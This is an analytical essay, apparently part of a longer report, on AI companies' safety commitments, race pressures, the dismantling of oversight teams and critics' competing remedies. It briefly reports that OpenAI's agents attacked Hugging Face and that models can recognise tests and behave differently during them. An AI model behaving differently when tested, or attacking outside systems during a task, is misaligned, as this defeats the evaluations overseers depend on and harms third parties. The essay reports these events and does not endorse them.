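The length of the risk section in Anthropic's share prospectus is not a good test of how seriously the company takes AI's dangers, because long risk sections mostly reflect lawyers' efforts to prevent lawsuits. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus and 50,400 in that of Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and has no obvious reason to warn of extinction. The founders' letter in Anthropic's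 prospectus is closer to advertising. The founders call Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization", and Ortutay writes that the company presents the share sale itself as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI.

AI companies have made both impressive promises and expensive sacrifices for safety. If their safety talk were mainly marketing, they should have made the promises and avoided the sacrifices. The promises include OpenAI's pledge of computing power and Google's plan to double its ethics researchers. But OpenAI also held back work on its most advanced model, and Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next big training run less than two weeks after it went public, when it had good reason to please new shareholders.

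Warnings about AI's dangers don't always please investors. Lennard (2026) noted in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that AI stocks fell in September after Altman, Amodei and Musk all urged a slowdown. But investors still bought Anthropic's shares two months later. Share prices over a few days are weak evidence either way.

The marketing argument can hold even if everyone is sincere, because real fear can raise as much money as pretense. Seymour accepts that Hubinger and Jacob Coxon believe what they say. Amodei has said openly that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded from years of covering companies that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark were sincere.

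Marketing may explain why companies announce safety teams, but it is a poor explanation for closing them. A company that profits from looking careful should keep these teams, particularly those that cost little. OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had seven employees, and closing it saved almost no money and brought the company bad publicity.

Critics use the related accusation of "regulatory capture" to mean opposite things. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Critics who make this charge usually worry that strict rules would protect big companies from smaller ones. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen warned of a government-approved cartel, according to Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized* (2023). Gebru, by contrast, says the companies are lobbying to police themselves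 to escape liability under existing laws.

Companies' lobbying should show whether Gebru's or Sacks's version is closer to the truth. OpenAI worked to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several American states, and the White House accord lets six companies write their own standards. Both facts fit Gebru's version better, but neither is much evidence about Anthropic, the company Sacks was accusing.

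### Good intentions under pressure

The structural argument assumes that most people at these companies mean well. A leader may sincerely fear a disaster but also know that waiting would mean losing customers, recruits and investors to a competitor. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives this argument a mathematical form, and Frimpong's "ethics suppression" describes how the competitive pressure might look to a review team.

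It can also explain why safety staff become a smaller share of a company without anyone deciding that they should. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear and that it had to keep releasing models to stay competitive, according to The Straits Times' summary in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). A manager choosing between hiring a safety tester and a salesperson can more easily estimate the salesperson's financial return. After a few thousand such choices, the company has a large sales department and an overstretched safety team, even if every manager thinks safety is important.

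If pressure is the main cause, staff should lose authority before they lose their jobs, because the delays from their objections hurt a company more than the expense of their salaries. Companies should also weaken their promises when rivals don't match them. Both have happened. Companies reassigned many more oversight staff than they dismissed, and four of them loosened their pledges to pause. Two of the four, Anthropic and OpenAI, cited what rivals might do. The recording of John Montgomery telling Microsoft's ethics team about pressure from the top is probably the best single piece of evidence for the structural argument.

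The structuralist view also implies that companies under the same pressure should come to resemble one another, and so far they haven't. Anthropic and xAI compete for the same customers and engineers, yet outside experts graded them about two letters apart, so leaders evidently have some room to choose. A structuralist can reply that Anthropic is young, rich and newly listed, and that its behaviour will drift towards the average. That may be right, but a structuralist should specify when this will happen. A reasonable test would be whether Anthropic's 100 transferred engineers are still working on safety after a rival has beaten one of its launches.

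People who hold this view usually conclude that only binding rules or independent bodies can resist the pressure. OpenAI's history casts doubt on independent bodies. In 2023 most members of its board had no financial stake in the company, and their main duty was to ensure safe AGI rather than financial returns. Yet after they dismissed Altman, the safety-minded directors had to leave. A legally independent board can still lose if the employees and investors it depends on oppose its decision. Zico Kolter's committee has since obtained the delays it asked for without resistance, though nobody knows whether it could obtain a delay of a year.

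Binding rules also have problems. American law required banks to appoint risk officers, but they don't seem to have made banks safer, so a rule has to give staff power as well as create their posts. Governments may also want the race to continue. The AI Now Institute describes the United States under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump as the industry's "chief enabler". A regulator that wants its own country's companies to win faces the same temptation as those companies to put winning ahead of safety.

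AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* argues that nobody will hold the industry accountable without confronting the power of the largest firms. Breaking up those firms would probably help with ordinary harms, since smaller companies find it harder to ignore a regulator. But in the race model, companies usually take less care when they have more rivals, so a breakup could also make a catastrophic accident more likely.

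### The case for staying at the frontier

Some defenders accept nearly all of this and draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if somebody is going to build very powerful AI regardless, it is better for a careful company to be among the leaders. Such a company can study dangers that appear only in the newest models, show customers that safeguards are affordable, and speak to governments with authority. Keeping up takes enormous sums of money, so the company must sell products and release them on time. On this view, a company that spent half its budget on safety and fell two years behind would have no influence.

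The argument that "if we don't, someone else will" has repeatedly led people to found competing companies. OpenAI was founded in 2015 partly out of fear of AI, to compete with DeepMind, which Google had bought. Former OpenAI employees then founded Anthropic because they didn't trust OpenAI, and Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, started xAI. Each of these companies could claim to be a safer alternative to the others. AI Now complains that the argument makes the race look inevitable and so helps to keep it going.

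Some invented numbers show what the argument depends on. Suppose that without the careful company, whoever wins the race has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The careful company joins. It wins half the time, and when it wins the chance is only 10%. If its rivals stay at 20%, the overall risk falls to 15%. But its arrival may make them hurry, and if their risk rises to 30%, the benefit is gone:

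0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%

If the careful company also cuts corners to keep up, and its own risk rises to 15%, its rivals' risk only has to rise to 25% to cancel the benefit.

The argument can therefore justify raising money and building large models, but it can't easily justify weakening safety staff, because the company's presence in the race is valuable only to the extent that it is more careful than its rivals. A defender might say that the company has to give up some care to stay in the race. That is true up to a point, but a company that is falling behind will always be tempted to think it can give up more.

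Some evidence suggests that working at the frontier of AI brings influence. When OpenAI called for shared limits in November 2026, people paid attention because it had one of the best models in the world. People also took Coxon's warning seriously because he had worked at two leading companies. But only modest evidence supports Amodei's hope that rivals will copy good practices.

### Team names, reporting lines and outside checks

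Other defenders object to how critics measure oversight. They say a team's name or an executive's title reveals little about the work. They are largely right about this, since OpenAI has closed teams but still has a fairly large safety staff.

If closing a team proves little, then numbers that make companies look good, such as Microsoft's count of people working on responsible AI or the size of Anthropic's enlarged safety team, also prove little. The argument also doesn't affect the evidence about how much authority safety staff have. A company that thinks outsiders are counting the wrong thing could publish what its safety staff recommended before each launch and what happened next.

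Defenders of OpenAI's merger say safety work belongs inside research. The interviews with ethics workers support the defenders' view of when safety work should happen, but not the decision to put a research executive in charge of safety staff.

Some people hope instead for scrutiny by outsiders, who don't depend on the company for promotion. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed want it to keep its promise of outside monitors. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), they also feared that the way OpenAI communicated their dismissals had chilled open disagreement about safety. OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and told Huo that it had not abandoned its safety commitment.

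Outsiders are better placed than employees to publish bad news and compare companies, but they are less likely to notice internal problems, such as persistent unusual activity on a server. To learn about these, they need employees who will talk to them. Outside checks therefore work best at companies that also have strong internal staff, which makes them a poor reason to reduce that staff.

### The case against oversight teams

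A few people think the companies were right to cut these teams because the teams slowed useful products for little benefit. Andreessen, the best-known advocate of this view, in 2023 rejected what he called "niche morality", meaning roughly the values of a small group of reviewers, and wanted companies to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can". Fortune counted this view as one of at least three extremes in the AI debate, along with warnings of doom.

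The defenders' case is stronger than their slogan. If an AI system speeds up the search for a drug by six months, then six months of extra review can lead to the deaths of patients who needed the drug, and newspapers will not report their names. Reviewers are also unelected, and users may dislike their ideas about which pictures or jokes a product should refuse. Research on organisations offers the defenders some support too, since specialist risk officers at banks may have made other managers less careful.

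But most of the ethics teams in the record can't have slowed products much, because they had no power to. Microsoft launched Bing Image Creator without adopting its ethics team's main proposals. Researchers asked a few product managers, and hardly any had heard of an ethics team at their company. These facts support the complaint that the teams achieved little, but undermine the complaint that they got in the way.

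Meta's risk reviewers are a better example for Andreessen's side, since no new feature could reach users without their approval. Automating the harmless cases may well have saved time with no downside. The argument is weakest for catastrophic risks. Delaying a useful product by three weeks is a real loss, but the company can still release it afterwards, while nobody can undo the release of a model that has helped someone start an epidemic.

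### Danger or distraction

Critics disagree most deeply over whether AGI is a real danger or a distraction from present harms. Both groups distrust the companies and cite the same team closures, which can make them look like allies.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, made a moral version of the distraction argument. In an interview quoted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she said that AI already harms low-paid workers, disabled people and others with little power, and that waiting for a threat that includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies these harms don't matter until then. Lennard is also suspicious of the timing, because executives began urging a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. That opposition may have influenced them, but Coxon's resignation days earlier and the attack on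 Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer seem simpler explanations.

The argument is weaker as a claim about cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into steps and questions most of them. Talk of extinction may not have caused the investment boom, since ChatGPT could have caused both. Investment in AI also doesn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with current harms, especially those that damage a brand. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from current harms.

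*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which people who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. The experiment tested individual readers, so it can't show whether funders, regulators or companies have a fixed amount of attention to divide between the two.

The record of team closures provides a little evidence about the companies. Ethics staff at Microsoft and Meta lost out to generative AI products rather than to people worried about AGI.

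Critics also disagree about what AI systems are. Seymour writes that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat, and that people who fear AGI mistake a regular pattern in a model's output for a real cause. A critic interviewed by Wired, whom Moskovitz (2026) quoted on social media, asked, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" Bridge builders need permits, and when a bridge collapses, investigators ask who built it so badly.

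The bridge comparison is right about responsibility, since OpenAI is answerable for what its agents did to Hugging Face whether or not those agents had goals in any deep sense. But it leaves out that models, unlike bridges, can recognise tests and behave differently during them. Safety staff who design tests have to plan for that, even if they agree with Seymour that nothing inside the model wants anything.

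Some people reject the choice between treating existential risk from AI as a real danger and treating it as a distraction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage done by existing systems can make other existential risks worse, even without AGI. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) thinks that AI carries many real risks but that fixating on extinction has made them harder to deal with. Specialists don't fit into two camps either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts were asked for their three greatest concerns over the next five years, and no more than 27% chose any one risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, followed by the concentration of power and disinformation.

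The critics' remedies differ more than their complaints do:

| Critic | View of AGI | Remedy | What it would mean for oversight staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salib | The companies themselves call it a grave danger | Fund safeguards to match the warnings | More safety staff, with more computing power |
| Robinson | A possibly irreversible danger | Nuclear-style safeguards and slower planning | More time and more authority |
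| Gebru and Torres | A harmful and untestable goal | Build systems for defined tasks | Testers for each product, and no AGI safety teams |
| Blili-Hamelin and colleagues | Too vague to guide research | Many specific goals, chosen by more people | More experts from outside computing |
| AI Now Institute | A myth that serves the largest firms | Reduce those firms' power | Less reliance on company staff |
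| Andreessen | A benefit that caution would delay | Build quickly | Few or none |

Some of these remedies are compatible. After the Hugging Face breach, a court could hold OpenAI liable under existing law, as Gebru would like, while an independent body investigated the cause and the company held back its next model. People who disagree about the risk of extinction could support all three.

Someone who shares Robinson's fears would see Anthropic's decision to move 100 engineers into safety as one of the most encouraging things any AI company did in 2026. But Gebru and Torres would have to regard it as 100 more people working on a project they think should not exist.
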